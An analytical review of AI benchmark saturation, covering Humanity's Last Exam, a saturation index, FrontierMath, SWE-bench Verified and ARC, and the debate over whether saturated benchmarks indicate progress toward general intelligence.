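Designers seem to have made newer benchmarks harder. On SuperGLUE, the first system scored 71.5, and systems passed the human baseline of 89.8 about twenty months later. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from 2025, the best system started at about 5%, yet the benchmark saturated in about fourteen months. This suggests faster progress, since far more of the test was left to solve, but it does not prove it. A percentage point on one test is not the same amount of progress as a point on another, and if all the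 problems in a set are about equally hard, a system that can solve the first few will soon solve nearly all of them.

The most direct way to set a benchmark's difficulty is to keep only questions that existing models get wrong, as the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam did. They logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and the roughly 13,000 questions that the models failed went on to human reviewers. GPT-4o, one of the models used as a filter, then scored 2.7% on the finished test. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores were partly by design. They attribute the filter models' above-zero scores to chance, because a model may get a question wrong on one attempt and right on another. The questions were also hard for Grok 2, which was not part of the filter and scored 3.0%.

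Filtering out questions that models already answer correctly can also raise the share of questions with wrong official answers. Suppose that experts submit 10,000 questions, of which 500 have a wrong official answer, and that models can solve 80% of the others. The filter removes 7,600 of the 9,500 sound questions. It keeps nearly all of the 500 faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The faulty share rises from 5% to about 21%, and human reviewers have to find these questions in a subject that few people know well.

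In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, estimated that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam were likely wrong. The benchmark's team partly replicated the finding. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of the test, so a 30% error rate there would lower the highest achievable score by about five percentage points, even if every other answer in the key were right.

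### An index of saturation

To compare benchmarks without relying on a human baseline, Akhtar and colleagues calculated a saturation index from each leaderboard. Let s_1 be the score of the best model and s_5 the score of the fifth best, both as fractions. First they express the gap between the two in standard errors:

R = (s_1 − s_5) / SE, where SE = √[(s_1(1 − s_1) + s_5(1 − s_5)) / n_eff].

The index is then

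S = exp(−R²),

which is 1 when the models are tied and falls toward 0 as they move apart. They call saturation "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9.

Unusually, the index uses an effective number of questions, n_eff, equal to the square root of the actual number n, so a test of 10,000 questions counts as one of 100. Suppose the first model scores 92% on such a test and the fifth scores 90%. The standard error is then about 0.040, so R is 0.49 and the index is 0.78, which counts as highly saturated. If all 10,000 questions counted, the standard error would be a tenth as large, R would be 4.9, and the index would be practically zero.

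An ordinary significance test would show a clear difference between the two models, as the second calculation does. Akhtar and colleagues discount benchmark size because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise dominate. That is understandable, but it means the index can indicate a tie where there isn't one. The cut-off of 0.7 has the opposite effect. It requires the top five models to lie within about 0.6 standard errors of each other, whereas the usual 95% criterion would count them as tied at up to 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to an index of only 0.02.

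These choices affect the benchmarks' classification more than their ranking. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full test sizes instead, the ranking stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five. The index is therefore more reliable for judging which of two benchmarks is more saturated than for counting how many are saturated.

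Subject to that caution, 29 of the 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or above, including 14 at 0.9 or above. Some of these may be stagnant rather than saturated, because the formula does not account for how much of the test remains unsolved. If the top model scores 21% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-ranked model scores 20%, the index is 0.97, higher than in the example above, although nearly four fifths of the test is unsolved.

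Older benchmarks were only somewhat more likely to be saturated. Of the benchmarks released within the past 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months. The trend is not statistically significant, and with only 60 benchmarks, a difference of this size amounts to two or three tests in each age group. Akhtar and colleagues also fitted a regression with nine kinds of predictor, which is a lot for 60 benchmarks. Age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects, but the effect of the number of questions is partly built into the index, since more questions mean a smaller standard error and so a lower score.

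They also conclude that keeping test answers private does not prevent saturation. But only four of the benchmarks had private test sets, too few to rule out even a large benefit.

Deveci and Ataman used a simpler test, counting a benchmark as passed if any model had scored 80% or more. Models had passed 27 of their 52 benchmarks. Of the remaining 25 benchmarks, 15 dated from 2025, eight from 2024, and two from earlier. They infer that models had passed nearly all benchmarks from before 2025, which is an overstatement. Even if all 27 passed benchmarks were from before 2025, the ten unpassed ones would make up more than a quarter of the benchmarks from that period. They also found that companies tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it. Any survey of benchmarks in current use, including the one by Akhtar and colleagues, is therefore likely to miss some that saturated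 and are no longer reported.

### From MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

MMLU has had several successors. The first notable one, MMLU-Pro (2024), offers up to ten answers per question, compared with MMLU's four, so random guessing scores about 10%. Wang, Ma and colleagues also removed trivial and faulty questions and added harder ones. Models scored 16 to 33 percentage points lower than on MMLU. This left more room to measure improvement, but the best model in the launch paper still scored 72.6%.

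Humanity's Last Exam followed in January 2025, and models initially scored between 2.7% and 13.4%. Phan and colleagues wrote that it was designed to be the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind, and thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. The version published in *Nature* in January 2026, titled *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, replaced "final" with "expert-level" in that description.

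By autumn 2026 the best score on the leaderboard at Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page was 54.8%, give or take 1.9 points, and the next was 46.5%. The test is therefore not saturated, since the leader is clearly ahead and much of the test is unsolved. (The index of Akhtar and colleagues comes to about 0.34 for this leaderboard, a "moderate" value.)

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) have nevertheless begun to replace it. They maintain a second version, HLE-Rolling, which they have corrected over the past year with the help of outside experts. On 17 September 2026 they released an update that replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a private reserve. Scale Labs says researchers will be able to move to HLE-Rolling once models approach the "noise ceiling" of the original, the point at which the remaining errors are mostly in the answer key. HLE-Diamond, a refined selection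 of 1,000 questions, followed on 22 September. A score on "Humanity's Last Exam" can now refer to any of three tests, and the scores are not interchangeable.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 and SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Tier 4, its hardest level, launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best system solved about 5% of them. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version with 43 problems, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September 2026 the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected set. The model then solved the only problem that no AI system had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

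The first and last scores come from different sets of problems, so the corrections may explain some of the rise, but they cannot explain most of it. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been faulty and every fault had made a problem impossible to solve, the corrections would account for less than half of the gain of more than 90 points.

SWE-bench, which *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* calls one of the most influential programming benchmarks, has 2,294 problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. A system has to change the code to fix the bug, and automated tests decide whether it succeeded. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a repaired version made up of 500 of these problems that software developers had checked by hand.

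In February 2026 OpenAI audited it again and recommended that people stop using it, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models most often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. For instance, a test might require a particular function name that the bug report never mentions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

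About 82 of the benchmark's problems, or 16%, are flawed. A programmer who fixed every bug correctly, but in their own way, might therefore score only about 84%. A model that had seen the original fixes could score higher by reproducing details that the tests require. Near the top, a higher score could therefore reflect memorization as easily as better programming. Akhtar and colleagues cite this as a plateau caused by the evaluation rather than by a limit on what systems can do. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

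### What designers build now

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes traditional reasoning tests as sets of text tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can complete within several hours, and better than machines can. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, followed this design and lasted about two years, partly because experts had tested one another's questions. Epoch now considers the design obsolete and recommends dropping at least one of its features.

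The easiest way to make a benchmark harder is to stop restricting it to text. Epoch's staff laid out the pieces of an IKEA product, labelled them, and asked models in which step of the manual each piece first appears. In May 2026 the best models scored around 40%, though people seemed able to finish the task in well under half an hour.

Designers can also make the tasks longer. In MirrorCode, which Epoch developed with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a system has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can read the documentation and run the original any number of times. Designers can raise the difficulty by picking a bigger program, from a few dozen lines of code up to millions. Even so, models could do many of the early tasks before the benchmark was released. One was to rebuild a text-formatting program of about 16,000 lines, which Adamczewski guessed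 would take an experienced engineer several weeks. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, thinks a benchmark that is saturated on release is still useful because it shows what systems can do. He suggests releasing small trial versions early, so that nobody spends six months on a benchmark that models can already pass.

Benchmark designers can also give up easy grading and rely on people who judge such work for a living. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions. Epoch suggests also submitting AI work to law reviews and short-story competitions, where judging would be slow and somewhat subjective, as it is for human entrants.

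The last option is to set tasks that no person has completed. FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, chosen so that a computer can check a proposed solution. Burnham says the hard part is finding problems that are unsolved, interesting and checkable all at once. Such a test has no human baseline, and nobody knows its ceiling, since some of the problems may have no solution that anyone can find. Epoch expects to treat each problem as a case study rather than rely on a simple accuracy score.

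## The view that saturation marks progress toward general intelligence

In November 2018 Ilya Sutskever, who had helped create AlexNet and was then research director of OpenAI, told a conference that "near term AGI [artificial general intelligence] should be taken as a serious possibility". Much of his evidence came from benchmarks, according to Synced's *OpenAI Founder* (2018). The error rate on ImageNet had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.1% in 2016, a standard score for English-to-French translation had risen from 37 to 45 in four years, and programs had beaten professional players at Go and the video game Dota 2. He said that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had "repeatedly and rapidly broken through 'insurmountable' barriers".

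In *Visualizing the deep learning revolution*, Richard Ngo (2023) collected examples from image generation, games, language and science, and observed that it was becoming hard to name a task that AI systems could not do. He attributed the progress mainly to making simple algorithms bigger, with little new theory, and pointed out that most experts had not foreseen it.

People who hold this view make four arguments, and the strength of each depends a good deal on the years it covers.

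### One family of methods

Before 2012, researchers in vision, speech and translation used separate toolkits, and experts had designed much of each by hand. Within a few years neural networks had become the main method in all three fields, and they went on to win at Atari and Go. The training procedure is recognisably the same in every case. The network produces an output, a formula measures how wrong it is, and an algorithm adjusts millions of numbers inside the network so that the error shrinks slightly. A procedure that can learn to tell dog breeds apart, transcribe speech and play Go presumably doesn't depend on features specific to any one of those tasks.

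This bears on general intelligence only if success in these fields will extend to the remaining ones. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, doubted that it would. According to Synced, he advised people to see deep learning "not as a universal solvent, but simply as one tool among many". His doubt was reasonable in 2018, because the fields where deep learning had succeeded had a lot in common. Each had a clear score and either a huge stock of examples or a simulator in which a program could practise for years. Running a small business offers neither the examples nor the simulator. The methods were also less uniform than the argument implies. AlphaGo, for example, combined its networks with a search through possible moves.

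Even if the methods were fully general, the systems they produced might not be. A method of teaching languages could work equally well for Finnish and Arabic, but a pupil who used it to learn Finnish still wouldn't know Arabic. In Sutskever's examples, the network that classified photographs could not translate a sentence, and the translation system could not play Go.

General methods are still some evidence of progress toward general intelligence, since anyone building a general system would want a way of learning that isn't tied to one field. But a person could accept everything on Sutskever's list and still think that AI in 2018 consisted of many specialized systems.

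### One model for many tasks

GPT-3 was the first prominent language model to do respectably on dozens of standard tests without any change to the model between them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes how OpenAI trained a network with 175 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of web pages, books and Wikipedia articles. The researchers then kept the parameters fixed. To test the model on translation, they put some English sentences and their French versions into the prompt, added one more English sentence, and let the model continue. To test it on general knowledge, they changed only the prompt. They usually included 10 to 100 worked examples, as many as would fit. Fine-tuning, which adjusts the parameters for each task, typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples and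 produces a separate version of the model each time.

The table compares GPT-3 with the best earlier results, most of which came from systems that had been fine-tuned for the task.

| Test | What it asks for | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | The last word of a passage | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 82.8% | 79.4% |
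| HellaSwag | The most plausible ending | 79.3% | 85.6% |
| SuperGLUE | Eight language tasks | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| DROP (F1) | Reading combined with arithmetic | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4% | 76.1% |

These results are impressive but very uneven. With 32 examples of each task, GPT-3 scored slightly higher on SuperGLUE than a version of BERT trained on about 125,000 examples, but 17 points below the record. On WiC, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, it did no better than chance, and rewording the prompt didn't help. The PIQA score may also be too high, because Brown and colleagues found signs of contamination.

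"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also tested GPT-3 on tasks that were unlikely to be in its training data. GPT-3 answered every two-digit addition correctly, 80% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit ones and a tenth of five-digit ones. It had not just memorised the three-digit sums, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 test problems. But a child who has learned to carry can usually add numbers two digits longer without such a large drop in accuracy.

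If general intelligence means breadth, a model that does many tasks well is general by definition, so the argument requires little more than a fair selection of tasks. The argument is harder to make if general intelligence means the ability to learn, because a model may use the examples in a few-shot prompt only to select a skill it already has. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training.

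MMLU measured this kind of breadth with a single score. Students had gathered its questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the psychology licensing exam. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) notes that the benchmark covers 57 subjects, which is also the number of Atari games in the usual set. Researchers exceeded the human score on the 57 games by training an agent on each game separately, whereas one unchanged model answers the questions in all 57 subjects.

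However, a model that can attempt a broad test does not necessarily have broad knowledge. *UL2* (2022) compared four models on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, without giving them any examples. Their scores ranged from 27.5% to 39.2%. The weakest model could attempt every subject, but it scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing.

### Gato and the price of breadth

DeepMind's Gato went further than GPT-3 by combining language with physical action. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained one network on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning photographs, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. They converted words, image patches, button presses and joint movements into one sequence of numbered tokens. Gato learned to predict the next word or action, much as a language model predicts text.

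Gato scored more than halfway from random behaviour to expert level on over 450 of the tasks. The "experts" were mostly other AI systems. For the simulated tasks, which made up most of the total, the researchers had recorded specialist agents, and they preferred to keep only the episodes in which an agent scored at least 80% of its best sustained level. Gato thus got its breadth largely by copying narrow systems, so it closely resembles Almanac, the imaginary system trained on 500 tasks.

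Training Gato on many kinds of tasks also seems to have made it worse at some of them. Gato matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games, while a similar agent that Reed and colleagues trained only on Atari beat the human average on 44. If learning to caption photographs and stack blocks had made Gato better at games, it should have outperformed the Atari-only agent. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger network might close the gap to specialist agents, and Gato was small, with 1.2 billion parameters. Their results show that one network can hold hundreds of skills, but they are much weaker evidence that learning some skills improved others.

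Reed and colleagues had hoped that such an agent could learn new tasks with little extra data. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains that Gato needed fine-tuning for tasks it had not seen, because its short memory left too little room for worked examples. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) called Gato the first big attempt at a unified model for agents that act in an environment, and expected more to follow. Yet *Making Universal Policies Universal* (February 2025) still described it as the agent trained on the most diverse set of tasks for such agents. Most of the later progress in breadth came from language models.

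In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever explained the attraction of language models. Improving a specialist system requires deciding what to train it on, but more pre-training, the initial training on a broad mass of text, made a language model better at everything, more or less uniformly. If that is right, the training method and the system it produced became general together.

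### Specialists before 2020, generalists after

Single models can support the view only for the last part of the decade. The systems that passed the human score on ImageNet, Atari, Go, SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE had all trained on the task they were tested on. The pre-trained model BERT is a partial exception because many record-setting systems started from it, but fine-tuning specialized each copy for one task.

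General language models were tested on MMLU, MATH and BIG-bench without such training, and at the end of 2022 they still scored below the best humans on all three.

The systems that saturated benchmarks were therefore specialists, while the most general systems still had plenty of room to improve on the tests meant for them. Saturation from 2012 to 2019 is good evidence that the methods were general, but very little evidence that the systems were. The evidence for general systems from 2020 to 2022, in the sense of breadth, is real but consists of middling scores on many tests. General models combined breadth with saturation only after 2022, when they scored above 90% on MMLU.

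### Successor tests as fresh ground

Researchers often built successor benchmarks from whatever current systems got wrong, so a system that had only learned the old test should have kept scoring poorly on the new one. Systems usually soon improved, and supporters of the view take this as evidence that the underlying ability had improved.

GPT-3's results give this view some support, because the model made headway on questions designed to fool earlier models without being trained on them. HellaSwag consists of items that fooled language models but were easy for people, who scored 95.6%. Given a few examples, GPT-3 scored 79.3%, ahead of the 75.4% scored by a smaller language model fine-tuned on the task. ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, was harder still. People wrote its questions over three rounds, trying to fool the models of the time. Every smaller version of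 GPT-3 performed at about chance, but in the third round the full model covered almost half the distance from chance to the best result at the time. GPT-3 was still far from mastering either test.

Saturation marks progress toward general intelligence only if the failures that benchmark designers pick are a fair sample of what machines still lack. Designers mostly picked failures that they could write down as text and score automatically, so the sample is probably skewed.

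The newer benchmarks also did not always test unfamiliar tasks. SQuAD 2.0 came with its own training questions, including unanswerable ones, and the systems that passed the human score had trained on them. Their success shows that the method could learn one more task from many examples, which sceptics never denied. Developers can also tailor training to a test that has no official training set. Sutskever told Patel that the people who design a model's later training take inspiration from the evaluations they want it to do well on, though he thought this happened inadvertently. Where benchmark designers had filtered out questions that models could already answer, part of the later rise in scores was easy to achieve.

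The argument is strongest when a model does well on a new kind of test before anyone has had time to train models for it. Few successes before 2020 meet that condition.

### Predictions that failed

In April 2020 Yonatan Bisk and colleagues argued in *Experience Grounds Language* that language models need more than text to learn from. They noted that doubling the size of the leading model had improved its LAMBADA score by only 1.5 percentage points, and concluded that adding ever more hardware and data was "not the path forward". The next month Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3, about ten times as large as the previous record holder, had raised the LAMBADA record from 68% to 76% with no examples in the prompt, and to 86% with examples.

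A tenfold increase in size is a little over three doublings. At 1.5 points per doubling, it should have added about 5 points, but it added 8. The other 10 points came from examples that showed GPT-3 that the answer should be a single word. The same examples lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points, so the ability to use them also came with size. The prediction therefore failed on the benchmark Bisk and colleagues cited, although LAMBADA could not settle their broader claim that text alone is not enough for full understanding.

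"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" made a similar prediction in March 2021. It said that if trends continued, increasing budgets and model size would be an impractical way to achieve strong mathematical reasoning, and that researchers would probably need new algorithms. Fifteen months later, Minerva raised the best score on MATH from 6.9% to 50.3%. Minerva was trained on extra mathematical text and chose its answers by voting among many attempts, so the MATH team could still argue that size alone was not enough. But they overestimated the obstacle, because neither of these methods required a new theory of mathematical reasoning.

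Sceptics' failed predictions support the view if they discredit the sceptics' reasons as well as their timing. Bisk and colleagues expected scaling to stop producing gains because text lacks something that experience provides. Gains continued for longer than they expected, which made that reason somewhat less convincing.

An obvious reply is that people remember the failed predictions that support their own view. Optimists have been wrong too, as with Minsky and Papert's summer project on vision. Optimistic claims are also harder to disprove. "Not the path forward" was tested within a month, but nobody can name the date by which a "serious possibility" would have been proved wrong. A fair count would need both sides to have recorded their predictions in advance, with probabilities, as forecasting contests require.

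### From "sparks" to human-level intelligence

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research argued in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI. They mostly avoided standard benchmarks, because they could not rule out that GPT-4 had seen the questions in training, and made up their own tasks, such as drawing a unicorn by writing code in a typesetting language. This was a sensible way to avoid contamination, but the researchers both chose the tasks and judged many of the answers, and they conceded that their approach was somewhat subjective.

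The boldest statement of this view is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026 by four scholars from philosophy, computer science and linguistics. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models are already generally intelligent. They define general intelligence by breadth (ability in many fields) and depth (strong performance within them), and they do not require perfection, because no human is perfect. "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too," Chen told Erika Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the University of California.

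Chen and colleagues set out three levels of evidence rather than relying on one decisive test. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They say that leading models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

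Alfredo Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, replied that the comparison with people is unfair. He argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do, whereas we do have one for language models, because engineers built them to predict text and know how that works. Establishing AGI would therefore require showing that the known mechanism can't fully account for a system's behaviour. This standard is too demanding, because it implies that no machine we fully understood could be intelligent, and that people would stop being intelligent once neuroscience was complete. Knowing that a model learned by predicting text also doesn't explain why it can solve one olympiad problem and not another.

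The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better version of the objection in the discussion below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple in a shop grew on a tree, but not once the shopper knows that people have been making convincing imitations. Maudlin argues that how a system came to produce its answers is likewise relevant evidence, and that ignoring it in the name of fairness to machines is a mistake. An exam result that would settle the matter for a person may therefore not settle it for a machine, though this doesn't show that the models lack intelligence.

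Critics also objected that language models need vastly more data than children do. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is just as good as one who reached it in one year. This is true of chess, but in making this argument they choose the breadth sense of general intelligence over the learning sense.

Sutskever, who stressed benchmarks heavily in his 2018 talk, now emphasizes learning. He told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and compared two students of competitive programming, one who becomes one of the best after 10,000 hours of practice and another who also does very well after 100. Both Sutskever and Patel expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought that current models resembled the first to an even greater degree. He also denied that a human being is an AGI in the usual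 sense of the term, because each person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and has to keep learning on the job.

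## The view that saturation shows skill and not intelligence

Sutskever's two students might get the same score in a programming contest, and the score would not show which of them had practised for 100 hours and which for 10,000. François Chollet, then at Google, based an account of intelligence on this point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a known task by building knowledge of the task into it or giving it more training data. If he is right, the saturated benchmarks of 2012 to 2022 may mostly show how much data and engineering went into the systems that passed them.

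### How developers buy skill

Chollet's simplest example is a lookup table. Suppose a program stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the move. With enough stored situations, it will play as well as anyone could want. But more entries don't help it with a different game, because its ability to generalise depends entirely on how it measures similarity, which never changes.

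François Chollet's "On the Measure of Intelligence" uses OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, as a real-world example. The system trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players at a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

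High skill seems to show intelligence because in people it usually does. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, using abilities that would have worked on many other things. A chess program may have become strong in some other way. Chollet uses this difference to answer the complaint that AI's critics keep moving the goalposts. He says critics who denied that chess programs think were right to look for the intelligence elsewhere, because it belonged to the engineers who worked out how to write the programs.

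This argument shows that a system with very little intelligence can get a high score, but not that any particular high-scoring system has very little intelligence. A system trained on a million examples might have needed only a thousand to reach the same score.

### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system is

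I = average over tasks T of [ω_T × θ_T × Σ_C p_C × GD / (P + E)].

The terms are as follows.

- The tasks T make up the *scope*, the range of tasks on which someone wants to judge the system. A system has no intelligence in general on this definition, only intelligence over some scope.
- θ_T is the level of skill that counts as having solved the task, and ω_T is the value that the evaluator places on solving it.
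- C is a *curriculum*, one possible course of training that brings the system to that level, and p_C is its probability. A system that reaches the level only half the time therefore gets about half the credit.
- P stands for *priors*, the share of a good solution that the system already contains before it starts on the task.
- E stands for *experience*, the relevant new information that the system receives during training, as a multiple of the information in the solution.
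- GD is *generalization difficulty*, the share of a good solution that neither the system's starting state nor the simplest perfect solution to the training examples supplies. If the test only repeats the training examples, GD is zero.

Chollet measures priors (P), experience (E) and generalization difficulty (GD) by the length of computer programs. The information in a solution is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A system's priors cover as much of the solution as they would shorten that program.

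Suppose that two systems, Quick and Slow, both learn a new board game well enough to win 90% of their matches. The shortest program that plays this well is 1,000 bits long. Each system starts with 200 of those bits, so P is 0.2 for both. The training games and the starting state together leave 500 bits unexplained, so GD is 0.5. Each practice game offers 10 bits that the system has not yet absorbed. Quick needs 30 games, which makes E equal to 0.3. Slow needs 480 games, which makes E equal to 4.8. (E can exceed 1 because Slow has to receive the same information many times before it sinks in, and each time counts.) If the task has a value of 1 and training always goes the same way, the results are

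Quick: 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.9

Slow: 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 4.8) = 0.09.

A benchmark would show a tie at 90%, but Quick is ten times as intelligent on this task.

A third system also wins 90% of its matches, but it never practises, because its designer wrote the finished 1,000-bit program into it. Its priors are 1 and it has nothing left to generalise, so its GD and its intelligence are both 0.

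The definition also affects how few-shot scores should be interpreted. GPT-3 saw only a handful of examples of a task in its prompt, but anything relevant it had picked up from its training text counts among its priors. Under this definition, a given score on a logic test indicates much less intelligence if the system has read a million similar questions, while knowledge of French history makes almost no difference. Without some estimate of those priors, a few-shot score doesn't show how efficiently the model learns.

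### Trouble with the formula

Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system. Gurevich (2024) points out in *On a measure of intelligence* that no procedure can compute the length of the shortest program in general, or even approximate it to within a fixed error. The results also depend on the programming language. Suppose that a task's generalization difficulty (GD) is 1 bit divided by 100 bits, or 0.01. In a language where every program takes a million more bits to write, the same ratio is 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, or almost exactly 1, so the task's rating goes from almost no generalization to nearly the maximum.

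That language is absurd, and Gurevich allows that one could in principle choose a sensible language in advance. He also thinks Chollet's approach does not really rest on this mathematics, which seems right. Chollet's argument that skill alone does not show intelligence requires only the rough idea that a score means less when the system had more help.

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant raised a more serious problem in a reply that Gurevich quotes. Valiant says that Chollet has a model but that it is unclear what real phenomenon it corresponds to. People also call someone intelligent for knowing a lot or reasoning well about familiar matters, and Chollet's formula counts neither. Chollet partly anticipates this by saying that other definitions may be valid and that he wants his to be useful for research, so someone who takes general intelligence to mean breadth need not accept his definition.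 His argument shows that learning ability can't be inferred from benchmark scores, but it doesn't refute the inference from scores on many benchmarks to broad competence.

### Mitchell's first step and Marcus's wall

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, disputes the same inference in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The first of the four fallacies she describes is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that each narrow success is a first step toward it. She takes the idea from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose brother Stuart compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Mitchell also argues that the names of benchmarks encourage the mistake. People can easily report a high score on the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE)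 as general language understanding.

The monkey comparison works only if the early successes contributed nothing to what came later, as climbing trees contributed nothing to rocketry. But GPT-3 was built with methods developed fairly directly from those that won at ImageNet and translation, and it could attempt far more tasks than the earlier systems. So narrow success was sometimes a step toward broader systems. Mitchell can reply that nobody was justified in assuming this in 2015, and that breadth is still not the flexible understanding she had in mind.

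She and her colleagues later tested this directly in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025). They gave models simple visual puzzles in text form and asked for the rule as well as the answer. The best models answered about as accurately as people, but their rules relied on surface features more often than people's did, a shortcut that accuracy alone would not reveal.

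In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Gary Marcus argued that deep learning suits tasks where rough answers will do and fails on unusual cases. He also argued that the much-cited gains from scale were gains at predicting text, which is not the same as understanding it. Progress, in his view, would require combining neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI.

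The title turned out to be a poor forecast about benchmarks. Minerva's jump on MATH came three months later, and MMLU was close to saturation within a few years. Marcus's claim that scale alone would not be enough has held up better, as results on Chollet's benchmark show.

Marcus has not softened his position. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, responded to GPT-6 Astra by posting "AGI has arrived". According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester agrees with Marcus about Huang but accuses him of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped to write a definition of AGI based on the abilities of a well-educated adult, but now cited ten requirements from a bet, several of which sound more like superintelligence. The charge is only partly fair,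 because Marcus made that bet with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage in December 2024 and did not invent the conditions in response to Astra. But he has endorsed two standards and should say which one a system has to meet.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet also designed a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI-1), to make it hard for developers to raise scores through built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data. Results on it can therefore be used to test his view.

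Each ARC task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, for example by filling in the missing part of a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker sees a new first grid and has to draw the second, with every cell correct, in at most three attempts. Every task has a different rule, so memorising old rules should not help much. The tasks avoid language and school knowledge. They assume only that the test-taker understands that the world contains objects and that some things pursue goals, and can do some simple counting and geometry. Psychologists call this core knowledge, and infants seem to have it or acquire it very early. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks private.

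His evidence about people was thin at first. Three people with high IQs tried the tasks, and at least one of them solved each.

The first years of ARC results strongly supported Chollet's view. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a comment by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). Between those two models, the leading score on MMLU roughly doubled. If larger models had been getting more intelligent in Chollet's sense, their ARC scores should have risen sharply too. The winner of a 2020 contest scored about 20% with a program that tried enormous numbers of combinations of hand-written operations.

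In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% when OpenAI gave it 172 times as much computing power. Unlike earlier models, o3 worked through long chains of reasoning before it answered. It had trained on the public ARC tasks, but Chollet still called the result a surprising and important jump and said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models could not.

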